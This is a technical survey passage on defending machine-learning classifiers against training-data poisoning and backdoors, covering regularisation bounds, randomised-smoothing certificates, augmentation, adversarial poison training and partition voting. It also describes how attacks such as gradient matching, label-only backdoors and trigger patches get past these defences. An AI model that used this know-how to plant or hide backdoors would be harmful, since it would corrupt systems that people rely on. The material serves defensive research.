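Some models have a guarantee that covers groups of any size. Suppose the loss on each example is convex in the parameters $w$ and its gradient norm never exceeds $L$ (a Lipschitz constant of $L$). An attacker replaces $m$ of the $n$ examples. Let $F$ and $F'$ be the penalised training loss before and after the change, with minimisers $w$ and $w'$.

1. At $w'$ the gradient of $F'$ is zero. The gradient of $F$ there differs only through the $m$ replaced examples. Each contributes one old gradient and one new one, both of length at most $L$ and both divided by $n$. So $\|\nabla F(w')\| \le 2Lm/n$.
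2. The penalty gives $F$ a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. Moving a distance $r$ from its minimiser $w$ therefore produces a gradient of length at least $\lambda r$, so $\|\nabla F(w')\| \ge \lambda\|w'-w\|$.
3. Putting the two together,

$$\|w'-w\| \le \frac{2Lm}{\lambda n}$$

With $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the parameters move by at most 0.2, whatever the attacker puts in the 100 replacements. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, satisfies the conditions with $L = 1$ if no input vector is longer than 1. The score $w \cdot x$ of any input then also moves by at most 0.2, which certifies that the attacker cannot change the label of an input whose score is more than 0.2 from the decision boundary.

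A larger $\lambda$ tightens the bound, but it also shrinks the scores. At the minimum, the penalty's gradient $\lambda w$ balances the average gradient of the loss, so $w$ has length at most $L/\lambda$, which is 10 in this example. For any $\lambda$, the bound is a fraction $2m/n$ of this maximum length, here 2%. Once the penalty is strong enough to shrink the scores in proportion to the bound, raising it further protects no more labels.

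When $\lambda$ is fixed, the bound depends on the share of poisoned data, $m/n$. But developers often weaken the penalty as the dataset grows. If they set $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/n$, the $n$ cancels and the bound depends only on the number of poisoned points, $m$.

Three common situations fall outside the proof:

- **Unbounded features.** An extreme input can produce a gradient longer than any $L$, the same gap that Huber's loss leaves in regression. Clipping the inputs, or the gradients themselves, restores a limit.
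- **Squared loss.** Its gradient grows with the residual, so no single $L$ holds for all parameter values. A finite bound returns if the developer limits both inputs and labels, because the penalty then limits the weights too.
- **Deep networks.** Their loss has many valleys, and an ordinary penalty does not merge them into one. Step 2 fails, because a small gradient no longer implies that two solutions are close, and a few poisoned points may tip training into a different valley.

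### A ridge regression by hand

A small example shows what the penalty does when an attacker can choose an extreme point. Ten clean points sit at $(1, 1)$ and the attacker adds one at $(5, -5)$. The model is a line through the origin with slope $w$. Ridge regression minimises $\sum(y_i - wx_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$, which gives

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

This version adds the penalty to the sum of squared errors, so $\lambda$ is on a larger scale than before. Without a penalty, adding the poisoned point changes the slope from $10/10 = 1$ to $(10-25)/(10+25) = -0.43$.

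| $\lambda$ | Slope on clean data | Slope with one poisoned point | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.43 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −0.38 | 1.04 |
| 35 | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.44 |
| 350 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

At $\lambda = 35$ the shift is less than a third of what it was without a penalty, but the clean fit is now badly biased and predicts 0.22 where the right answer is 1. The slope still changes sign, and no value of $\lambda$ can prevent this, because the poisoned point changes $\sum x_i y_i$ from 10 to −15 and $\lambda$ appears only in the denominator. Relative to the clean slope at the same $\lambda$, the shift grows from 1.4 times without a penalty to almost twice at $\lambda = 35$.

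Limiting the range of the data would have worked better. If the developer had clipped every value to between −1 and 1, the poisoned point would have become $(1, -1)$ and the slope would have been $9/11 \approx 0.82$ without any penalty.

The influence function overestimates the shift here because it ignores the curvature that the poisoned point itself adds. At $\lambda = 0$ it predicts a shift of 5, but the true shift is 1.43. At $\lambda = 35$ it predicts 0.68, but the true shift is 0.44.

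A similar formula exists for backdoors. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker inserts $m$ near-identical examples carrying the trigger, all with target label $y_t$. If clean examples have little effect on triggered inputs, the score on such an input moves by

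$$\Delta f = k_0\, y_t\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + k_p m}$$

where $k_0$ is the similarity between the input and the poison, and $k_p$ is the poison's similarity to itself. When both are 1, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, it takes 100 copies to move the score halfway to the target. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it takes 1,000. A stronger penalty raises the attacker's costs in proportion, but enough copies always succeed.

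### Fixed penalties and re-tuned penalties

At first, experiments on whether regularisation helps against real attacks looked discouraging. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three linear methods used to detect malware in PDF files: ridge regression, LASSO (linear regression with an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values) and the elastic net, which mixes the two penalties. The models classified each file by how often each of 114 keywords occurred in it. They trained on 300 files, and the attacker added up to 75 more, or 20% of the total, adjusting their keyword counts by gradient steps to do the most harm.

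Poisoning raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did only slightly better. An attacker who had never seen the training files and worked from a similar set did about as much damage. Xiao and colleagues had capped each keyword count at 20, and warn that without a cap an attacker could influence training arbitrarily, as one would expect from the stability bound.

In three papers, beginning with *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues objected that a developer facing poisoned data would not keep a penalty chosen for clean data. Xiao and colleagues had chosen the best $\lambda$ from a range but did not say whether they chose it again at each level of poisoning, and their attack treats $\lambda$ as a constant.

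In the alternative set-up, the developer holds a small set of trusted examples, $D_{\text{val}}$, and chooses the penalty that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker knows this, knows the trusted examples too, and chooses the poisoned points $D_p$ to make that loss as high as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\;\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad\text{where}\quad w^* = \arg\min_{w}\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p, \lambda, w)$$

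Solving this problem exactly is infeasible, so the experimenters differentiate back through a limited number of training steps. They repeatedly adjust the poisoned points to raise the loss on trusted data, and the strength of the penalty to lower it. This procedure finds a local solution, so a stronger attack may exist.

*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) illustrates the idea with two clusters of points and one poisoned point. The poisoned point swings the decision boundary of a logistic regression trained without a penalty, but barely moves it when the penalty is strong. The best penalty strength depends on where the poisoned point lies, and is largest where the point would otherwise do the most harm.

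The full experiments used pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 0s and 8s. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) repeated them with more data and heavier poisoning.

| | Xiao and colleagues, 2015 | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2020 | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Malicious or harmless PDF | 0 or 8; T-shirt or pullover; dog or fish | 0 or 8; trousers or pullover; aeroplane or frog |
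| Training examples | 300 | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted examples | None | 171 | 500 or 1,000 |
| Largest share of poison | 20% | 16.6% | 35% |
| Models | Linear | Logistic regression, small neural network | Logistic regression, small neural networks |

In both rounds, the attack worked well against logistic regression with little or no penalty, and about as well when the developer had tuned the penalty on clean data and kept it fixed. A large fixed penalty kept the error fairly steady under attack but raised it without an attack, especially on the aeroplanes and frogs. The model with a re-tuned penalty matched the unregularised model on clean data, and under heavy poisoning it performed about as well as the model with the large fixed penalty. The re-tuned penalty grew as the poison increased, then levelled off.

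The neural networks followed the same pattern. In 2020, a network with almost no penalty reached an error of 12% at the highest level of poisoning. With a re-tuned penalty, the error rose moderately and levelled off once about 10% of the data were poisoned. The 2023 experiments found that regularisation helped the networks more than logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more scope to manipulate it. Giving each layer its own penalty added little protection, although the penalties chosen for the later layers rose fastest, which suggests that the attack mostly affects those layers.

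The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since both find that a penalty tuned for clean data gives weak protection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that a developer can get stronger protection by retuning the penalty after the training data is poisoned, provided there is trustworthy data to tune it on.

### The need for trusted data

The result depends heavily on the validation data being free of poison. If they aren't, the penalty with the lowest validation loss may be the one that lets the model fit the poison. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data into parts for fitting and parts for checking, doesn't solve this, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues expect poisoned points in every split. TRIM users face the same difficulty when estimating how many points to drop.

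The trusted set was a tenth of the size of the training set in most of the 2023 tests, and a fifth for the aeroplanes and frogs. With a re-tuned penalty, smaller trusted sets gave lower test error on the digits and clothes but higher error on the aeroplanes and frogs. The attacker in these tests also sees the trusted examples, and with more of them can craft poison that does damage beyond those images. A developer who keeps the trusted set secret might benefit more from enlarging it.

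Someone with 500 trusted examples could also train on them directly, which may give a fairly accurate model for telling 0s from 8s. The experiments include no comparison with this simpler approach, so they show that re-tuning the penalty beats keeping it fixed, but not that re-tuning is the best use of trusted data.

Re-tuning also makes the validation data a target. An attacker who can tamper with it can push the penalty down, which exposes the model, or up until the model underfits. Even with clean validation data, poison drives the penalty up. At high levels of poisoning, the model ends up about as accurate as one that was over-regularised from the start, so the attacker has done some damage through the defence itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang which suggests that a stronger penalty can sometimes make outlier detectors less effective.

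All of these attacks were indiscriminate. Targeted poisoning and backdoors barely affect the loss on ordinary examples, so a developer measuring loss on a trusted set of ordinary examples would have no reason to raise the penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

### L1 penalties

The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the model uses only some of its features. It adds no curvature, so the stability bound does not apply, and it can remove a real relationship while keeping a false one created by a poisoned point. This happens with the ten clean points and one poisoned point when we minimise $\tfrac12\sum(y_i-wx_i)^2 + \lambda|w|$ with $\lambda = 12$. On the clean data the slope is zero, because $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ is too small to overcome the penalty. With the poisoned point the sum is −15, and the slope is $(-15+12)/35 = -0.09$.

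Xiao and colleagues saw a similar result on the PDF files. With less than 5% poison, the features that LASSO selected overlapped with its original choice about as much as a random selection would. Ridge was more robust, and they suggest this is because it spreads weight over more features, so each training point has less effect on any one of them.

How well regularisation limits poisoning may depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a feature-selection problem in which LASSO is very likely to withstand an attacker who cannot see the training data but is highly vulnerable to one who can. In each dataset, a few poisoned points can make LASSO select one unstable feature, but the attacker must see the data to know which feature that is. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not how common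 they are. Xiao and colleagues' attacker did well with only a similar dataset.

With a trusted set for tuning, L1 regularisation limited the error about as well as L2 in the 2023 experiments. L2 kept the choice of important features more stable when the penalty was large.

### Training time and deeper networks

Stopping training early limits how far the parameters can move from their initial values, so it acts somewhat like a penalty. If a model learns common patterns before rare ones, a short run might also end before the model learns the poison. The closest recent evidence comes from Granziol, who trained 110-layer image classifiers on the CIFAR datasets for either 90 or 450 epochs (passes through the data). The attacker added a small L-shaped trigger to 2% of the images and gave them the target label.

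These networks used a different penalty from weight decay. It charges the model for how steeply its loss changes when the input image changes:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L(w; x)\|^2$$

A backdoor works only if a small patch of pixels has a large effect, and this penalty discourages such sensitivity. Granziol shows that in linear regression the penalty reduces to a stronger ridge penalty.

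| Penalty $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Backdoor success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Backdoor success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

With the strongest penalty and a short run, the backdoor almost disappeared. Training five times as long added about four points of accuracy but restored most of the backdoor. This comparison is not quite a test of early stopping. Each run lowered its learning rate on a schedule fitted to its length, so the short run differs from the first part of the long one.

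Granziol sees evidence that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the improvement is small. At a backdoor success rate of about 82%, the longer run is 1.4 points more accurate. At about 71%, a long run with the strongest penalty and a short run with the middle one are almost equally accurate. No long run in the table comes near the 6.63%.

The attacker in these runs had access to the training pipeline, which is more access than most robust training methods assume. When Granziol used a fixed poisoned dataset instead, the results were similar, though the attack was slightly less successful. Increasing the penalty also reduced the success of a second trigger, a faint warping of the whole image, by more than it reduced the model's accuracy.

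Granziol claims that the penalty, combined with randomly cropped and flipped training images, produces the first known neural networks immune to data poisoning. The results show only that one strong setting of the penalty stopped one kind of trigger, at an accuracy of 75%, against an attacker who had not designed the poison to get past it. The network design dates from 2016 and the images are tiny, so the result may not carry over to the large models that developers train today.

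## Adding noise to training data, augmenting it and mixing it

A developer can change the training data at random instead of limiting how closely the model follows it. A poisoned point usually depends on an exact detail, such as a label, a few pixels in a fixed place, or a faint pattern the attacker has tuned to one target. Random changes destroy that detail in some examples and blur it in others. They interfere less with what the model learns from clean data, because it can learn the same thing from thousands of examples.

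Some of these methods come with a certificate, while others have only withstood the attacks researchers tried. The certified ones use randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over random noise. Researchers first used smoothing to protect trained models from small changes to their inputs. They protect against poisoning by smoothing the whole procedure of training on a dataset and then making a prediction for one test input.

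### Flipping labels at random

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can change training labels but not inputs. In a task with two classes, the developer flips each training label independently with probability $q < 1/2$, trains a model and predicts the label of the test input. The final output is the label that is more likely to be predicted over the random flips, and $p$ is the probability of that prediction.

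Suppose the attacker flips one label before this procedure starts. Any particular set of noisy labels could have arisen from either the clean or the poisoned starting labels, and it leads to the same prediction in both cases. Only its probability differs. If the noisy label on the attacked example agrees with the starting label, it contributes a factor of $1-q$ to this probability, and otherwise a factor of $q$. The hostile flip swaps the two, so no set of noisy labels becomes more than $(1-q)/q$ times as likely as before. The losing label had a share of $1-p$, and the prediction is safe if

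$$(1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{q} < \frac{1}{2}$$

To survive one hostile flip, the winning label needs more than two thirds of the vote when $q = 0.4$ and more than 94.4% when $q = 0.1$. Heavier noise hides a hostile flip better, but it also makes the models worse, which shrinks the majority.

Applying the same factor once for each of $r$ hostile flips gives a valid bound but a wasteful one, because few sets of noisy labels change in probability by the full amount. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. For $r$ flips it equals $r(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. A general theorem on smoothing guarantees the prediction as long as this divergence is at most $-\tfrac12\log(4p(1-p))$, so the certificate covers

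$$r \le \frac{-\log\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

| Winning label's share of the vote | Flips certified with $q = 0.1$ | Flips certified with $q = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 19 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 48 |

The formula is somewhat loose. With a 99% vote and $q = 0.1$, it certifies no flips, although the argument for a single flip certifies one. An exact but slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips as the formula. Under either method, certifying many flips requires a nearly unanimous vote. A developer who estimated the vote by training models on random labels would need a huge number of models to show that the losing share was small enough.

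Linear models avoid this problem. When a developer fits labels of 0 and 1 by least squares, the score of a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the inputs. The model outputs 1 if the score is at least one half. Random flips turn the score into a weighted sum of independent coin tosses, and the Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, limits how often such a sum lands on the wrong side. If the model predicts 1 and $\tilde y_i$ is the noisy label,

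$$P\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \tilde y_i \le \tfrac12\Big) \le \min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\alpha_i \tilde y_i}\right]$$

A computer quickly finds the best $t$, which gives an upper limit on $1-p$ to put into the formula for $r$. The developer draws no random labels, and the certificate holds with certainty instead of high probability. Adding a ridge penalty to the fit raised certified accuracy on handwritten 1s and 7s at almost every budget, with a moderate loss of ordinary accuracy.

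Least squares needs good features to work on images. Rosenfeld and colleagues took features from networks trained on other classes or without labels, so that poisoned labels could not affect the features. The table shows their certified accuracy at the best noise level for each budget.

| Task | Training examples | Smaller budget | Certified accuracy | Larger budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer |
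|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 100 flips | 89.2% | 1,000 flips | 66.7% | 50% |
| Dog or fish | 1,800 | 25 flips | 80.8% | 100 flips | 51.7% | 50% |
| Positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 25 flips | 64.7% | 100 flips | 53.9% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 50,000 | 100 flips | 62.3% | 400 flips | 12.0% | 10% |

With at most 23 flips on the dog and fish images, the experimenters could change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of test images, while the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3%. The best noise level here was $q = 0.0001$, so most noisy copies of the 1,800 labels contain no flips. By the formula, a certificate against 23 flips at this noise level requires the losing label's probability to be below about $10^{-184}$, which only an exact calculation can establish.

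Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels with the most weight in each prediction. On the digits, accuracy under this attack was less than ten points above the certified accuracy, so the certificates are close to the true limit. They suggest that the defence also covers clean-label poisoning, reasoning that altering an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label, but their proof applies only when the inputs are fixed. Levine and Feizi later certified substantially greater robustness to label flips by voting among models trained on separate parts of the data.

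### Adding noise to inputs

Backdoors usually involve changes to the inputs, so a certificate against them needs noise there too. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) tried this on 100 handwritten 1s and 7s with pure black and white pixels. They trained 10,000 small networks, each time randomly changing a tenth of all training pixels, training labels and test pixels. The networks' vote was certifiably correct on 36% of test images if the attacker changed at most two pixels or labels in total. Always answering with the same digit would be right about half the time whatever the attacker did, and Wang and colleagues call the method's effectiveness limited.

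Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every training input, train a model, and repeat with fresh noise up to 1,000 times. The models then vote. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. If the attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to each training input $i$, the prediction does not change as long as

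$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The left side combines the changes to all the poisoned inputs. If $r$ images carry the same trigger $\delta$, it equals $\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|$. It grows with $r$ because the noise differs from image to image and averages out, while the trigger is the same every time.

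This limit is very small. Even if all 1,000 models agree, allowing for sampling error at RAB's 99.9% confidence level lowers $p_A$ to about 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the right side is then about 1.23. The certificate therefore covers changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) in a single training image, which gives a left side of 1, but not changing the same pixel in two images, which gives 1.41.

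Weber and colleagues tested triggers of size 0.1, equivalent to brightening one pixel by a tenth of its range. They fine-tuned existing networks on 0.1% of the MNIST digits or the CIFAR-10 images, and on 1% of ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Among test images on which the backdoor had worked against an ordinary model, RAB was certifiably correct on 23% to 25% for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 9% to 16% for ImageNette. Its measured accuracy on the same images was about 40% for the first two datasets and 30% to 39% for ImageNette. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 0.3 points on MNIST and by roughly 1 to 4 points on the others.

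Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues also add noise to each test image. They derive this noise from a hash of the trained model, so it is fixed for each model and the proof still holds. Adding noise to the test images raised certified accuracy on ImageNette at small distances from around 20% to around 80%.

RAB's certificate does not cover changed labels. It compares the poisoned model with one trained on the same labels but without the trigger in the images, so any labels the attacker has changed are wrong in both. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still defeat the system.

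### Combining noise with random samples

RAB keeps every poisoned image in every training run. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) reduces the number of poisoned examples per run by training on a random "bag" of $k$ examples, with repeats allowed. It also randomly changes some of the features and labels in the bag, and some features of the test input. If 1% of the data are poisoned and $k = 100$, a bag contains one poisoned example on average, and 37% of bags contain none. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) had already shown that bagging gives a certificate without added noise.

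BagFlip certifies how many training examples an attacker can poison without changing a prediction. Each poisoned example can be changed in up to $s$ places, which can include the label, and a trigger can change up to $s$ features of the test input. The size of each change doesn't matter, so turning a pixel from black to white counts the same as making it slightly grey. This suits small patches and software described by yes-or-no features. It is much less suited to faint patterns spread over a whole image, because they change nearly every pixel.

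The proof extends the probability-ratio argument for one label. The ratio between an outcome's probabilities under clean and poisoned data depends only on how many features match each version, so Zhang and colleagues can group outcomes instead of examining exponentially many. They report that BagFlip is at least as effective as earlier methods against attacks without a trigger and more effective against backdoors. They describe the certificates from RAB and Wang and colleagues as practically ineffective.

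Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine these methods in one framework. They set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and on the changes to each example's features, to its label, and to the test input. The developer can combine bagging with almost any noise on features and labels. BagFlip is less flexible because it uses the same noise and the same number of possible values for features and labels, so it cannot certify changed labels when, for example, pixels have two values and there are ten classes.

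An $f$-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It takes the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under the two, applies a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and averages the result:

$$D_f(\nu' \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[f\left(\frac{d\nu'}{d\nu}\right)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of noisy training sets and test inputs from the clean data, and $\nu'$ is the one from the poisoned data. The KL divergence in the label-flipping bound is one example of a divergence between them. Rose and Oprea bound the divergence for each source of noise separately and combine the bounds by general rules, so a new mixture of noises doesn't need a new proof.

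Bagging with Gaussian noise shows how the pieces fit. Suppose the attacker changes $m$ of $n$ examples by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ each. A bag with $s$ poisoned examples differs from its clean version by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{s}$. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ gives

$$\tau_f = \sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\;\delta_f\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $P(s)$ is the binomial probability of drawing $s$ poisoned examples and $\delta_f$ is the divergence between two normal distributions that far apart. One useful choice is total variation, the most that any event's probability can differ between the two distributions, for which $\delta(x) = 2\Phi(x/2)-1$.

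With 1% of the training data poisoned, bags of 100, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the poison can shift the vote by at most 0.48, so in a two-class task the prediction is safe if the winner has more than about 98% of the vote. With bagging alone, the shift could reach 0.63, and even a unanimous vote would not be safe. RAB does much worse against the same attack. With 60,000 training images, the 600 poisoned ones give a combined change of $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$, about 20 times the limit of 1.23.

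Rose and Oprea's experiments follow this pattern. On handwritten 1s and 7s with a backdoor of size 1, RAB certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the data were poisoned, while their method kept certified accuracy above 45% at 2% poison. This is a large improvement, but always predicting the same digit would do slightly better on two balanced classes.

Noise helps only if the attacker's changes are small. On the full set of digits, the certificate was much larger than bagging's when each poisoned image could change by 1, but nearly the same when it could change by 2. Hiding larger changes takes so much noise that the models can no longer recognise the images. Random labels did even more harm, because the label is the model's only information about the right answer. Adding label noise improved on plain bagging only in the tasks with two classes. The method also has to train 10,000 models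 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and the experiments cover only these two sets of small images.

### Augmentation and mixing

Developers routinely vary their training images to improve accuracy. They crop images at random, mirror them or add a little noise. Cutout covers a random square with grey. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Mixup blends two examples and their labels in a random proportion $\lambda$:

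$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

These changes weaken the link between a poisoned detail, or trigger, and its label. Mixup makes a trigger fainter and pairs it with part of another example's label. CutMix pastes many patches into images with unrelated labels, so the model is less likely to rely on any one patch. Cropping is less dependable. It can cut a trigger off the edge of an image, but it can also move the trigger around and teach the model to recognise it in more places.

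In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues proposed strong augmentations such as mixup and cutout as defences, claiming in their title that these protect "without an accuracy tradeoff". None of these methods has a certificate, and attackers can design poisons that get around them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) notes that gradient matching, which makes poisoned images push the model in the same direction as a mislabelled target would, had already been adapted to work despite augmentation. Plain random noise did little in the paper's tests, reducing the success rate of Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poison in the model's internal representation, from 100% to 90%.

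### Practising on fresh poison

Geiping and colleagues replace random changes with changes designed to do harm. Their method adapts adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to use as targets. In the main tests, each image had a 75% chance of going into the first group.
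2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, usually the commonest label among the images to poison.
3. Run a few steps of a known attack, making small changes to the first group so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train the model on both groups with their original, correct labels.

The model thus learns to classify the targets correctly even when poisoned data pushes it to misclassify them. The developer needs only five steps of gradient matching per batch, compared with 250 for a real attack, partly because the developer has the exact model and the attacker must use a substitute.

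Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials for most attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. In this table, the developer trained the networks against the same kind of attack that the attacker used.

| Attack | What the developer trained | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
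| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% |

Training with gradient-matching attacks also protected against the other attacks. It reduced the success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor to 3.3%, lower than training with that backdoor itself did.

The attacks were adaptive where possible, meaning that the attacker knew the defence and trained a substitute model with the same defence and settings. When the developer retrained an existing model, the attacker had that exact model. Geiping and colleagues also tried accounting for the defence's random changes when crafting the poison, but this weakened the attack. With only 20 trials, an observed success rate of zero does not rule out occasional success. Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the poisoning budget, up to 10% of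 the data.

The strength of the defence depends on how much of each batch the developer poisons. Against Bullseye Polytope, when the developer poisoned a quarter of each batch, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time and clean accuracy was 91.24%. Poisoning three quarters reduced the attack's success rate to 10%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 88.64% and increased the running time from 8 minutes to 40. An undefended model's accuracy was 91.97%. Two filters that look for unusual clusters or directions in the model's internal representation stopped this attack completely and kept accuracy above 91%. However, the experimenters gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a real developer would not know.

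### Large triggers and wrong labels

The attacks in the last table change training images only slightly. The RAB formula shows that a visible trigger would take far more noise to hide. Suppose an attacker puts a patch of four by four pixels on 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images. If the patch changes each of its 48 colour values by half their full range, the change to each image has a size of about 3.5, and the combined change is about 173. A certificate from 1,000 unanimous models would then need $\sigma$ to be about 70, which would obliterate the images, since the full range from black to white is 1.

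A developer can instead train the model not to rely on patches. Geiping and colleagues tested this against two triggers of that size, a noisy checkerboard and a Firefox logo, each added to 5% of the training images. The table includes one defence that adds noise to the gradients and one that filters the data.

| Training method | Success of checkerboard trigger | Success of logo trigger | Clean accuracy in the logo runs |
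|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 68.6% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Noise added to gradients | 50.2% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Pasting in patches of random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 91.9% |
| Pasting in patches of other images (CutMix) | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.2% |

Patches of random noise protected much better against the noisy checkerboard than against the logo, so the defender's patches have to resemble the real trigger. Patches from other images worked against both, with almost no loss of accuracy or added time, but the attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The experiments used the same two triggers against every defence, and an attacker who expected CutMix might choose a different one.

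Adding noise to the inputs does not correct a wrong label, and augmentation produces more mislabelled versions of the same photograph. Mixup dilutes the wrong label with the label of another example but still trains on it. An attacker can exploit this by changing only labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by choosing which labels to corrupt. RAB's certificate would not cover FLIP, because RAB measures only the combined change to the training images, which is zero when an attack alters only labels.

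## Training on separate parts of the data and taking a vote

Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data protects against changes of any size or kind to a training example, whereas adding random noise does not. A poisoned example can affect only the models trained on it, much as an outlier in median-of-means can affect only the mean of its own group.

### Bagging

The oldest method of this kind is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, in which each model trains on a random sample of the data, as in BagFlip, and the models then vote. Statisticians introduced bagging in the 1990s to make predictions more accurate. Biggio, Corona and colleagues proposed it as a defence against poisoning in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (2011). They argued that poisoned points are a kind of outlier, and earlier work had found that bagging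 reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most outlying points are less likely to be drawn. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

Ordinary bagging offers little protection in the worst case because its samples are large. If each sample is drawn with replacement and is as large as the training set, a given example appears in about 63% of the samples, so one poisoned point affects most of the models. A related method draws half the data without replacement, so one poisoned point affects half the models. Each model has to train on a small share of the data to keep a poisoned point out of most models, and this makes the individual models less accurate.

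### Deep Partition Aggregation

In partition aggregation, each example goes to exactly one model. Levine and Feizi call their version Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of partitions, $k$. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example's own content. Divide the hash by $k$ and use the remainder to assign the example to a partition. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
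2. Sort the examples in each partition and train one base model on them with a fixed random seed, so that the same partition always produces the same model.
3. To classify an input, collect one vote from each base model and output the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, output the one with the lower class number.

The developer uses a hash to assign examples to partitions because the attacker can insert and delete examples. If the developer instead assigned examples in rotation as they arrived, one insertion near the start would push every later example into a different partition and could change all $k$ models. The fixed seed and the sorting remove chance from training, which could otherwise change a base model's vote even when its partition stayed the same.

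The certificate follows from counting votes. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$, and suppose somebody inserts or deletes $\rho$ examples in total.

1. Each of these examples belongs to one partition, so at most $\rho$ partitions change.
2. A partition that has not changed produces the same base model and the same vote, so at most $\rho$ votes change.
3. The winner loses at most $\rho$ votes and any rival $c'$ gains at most $\rho$, so the gap between them narrows by at most $2\rho$.
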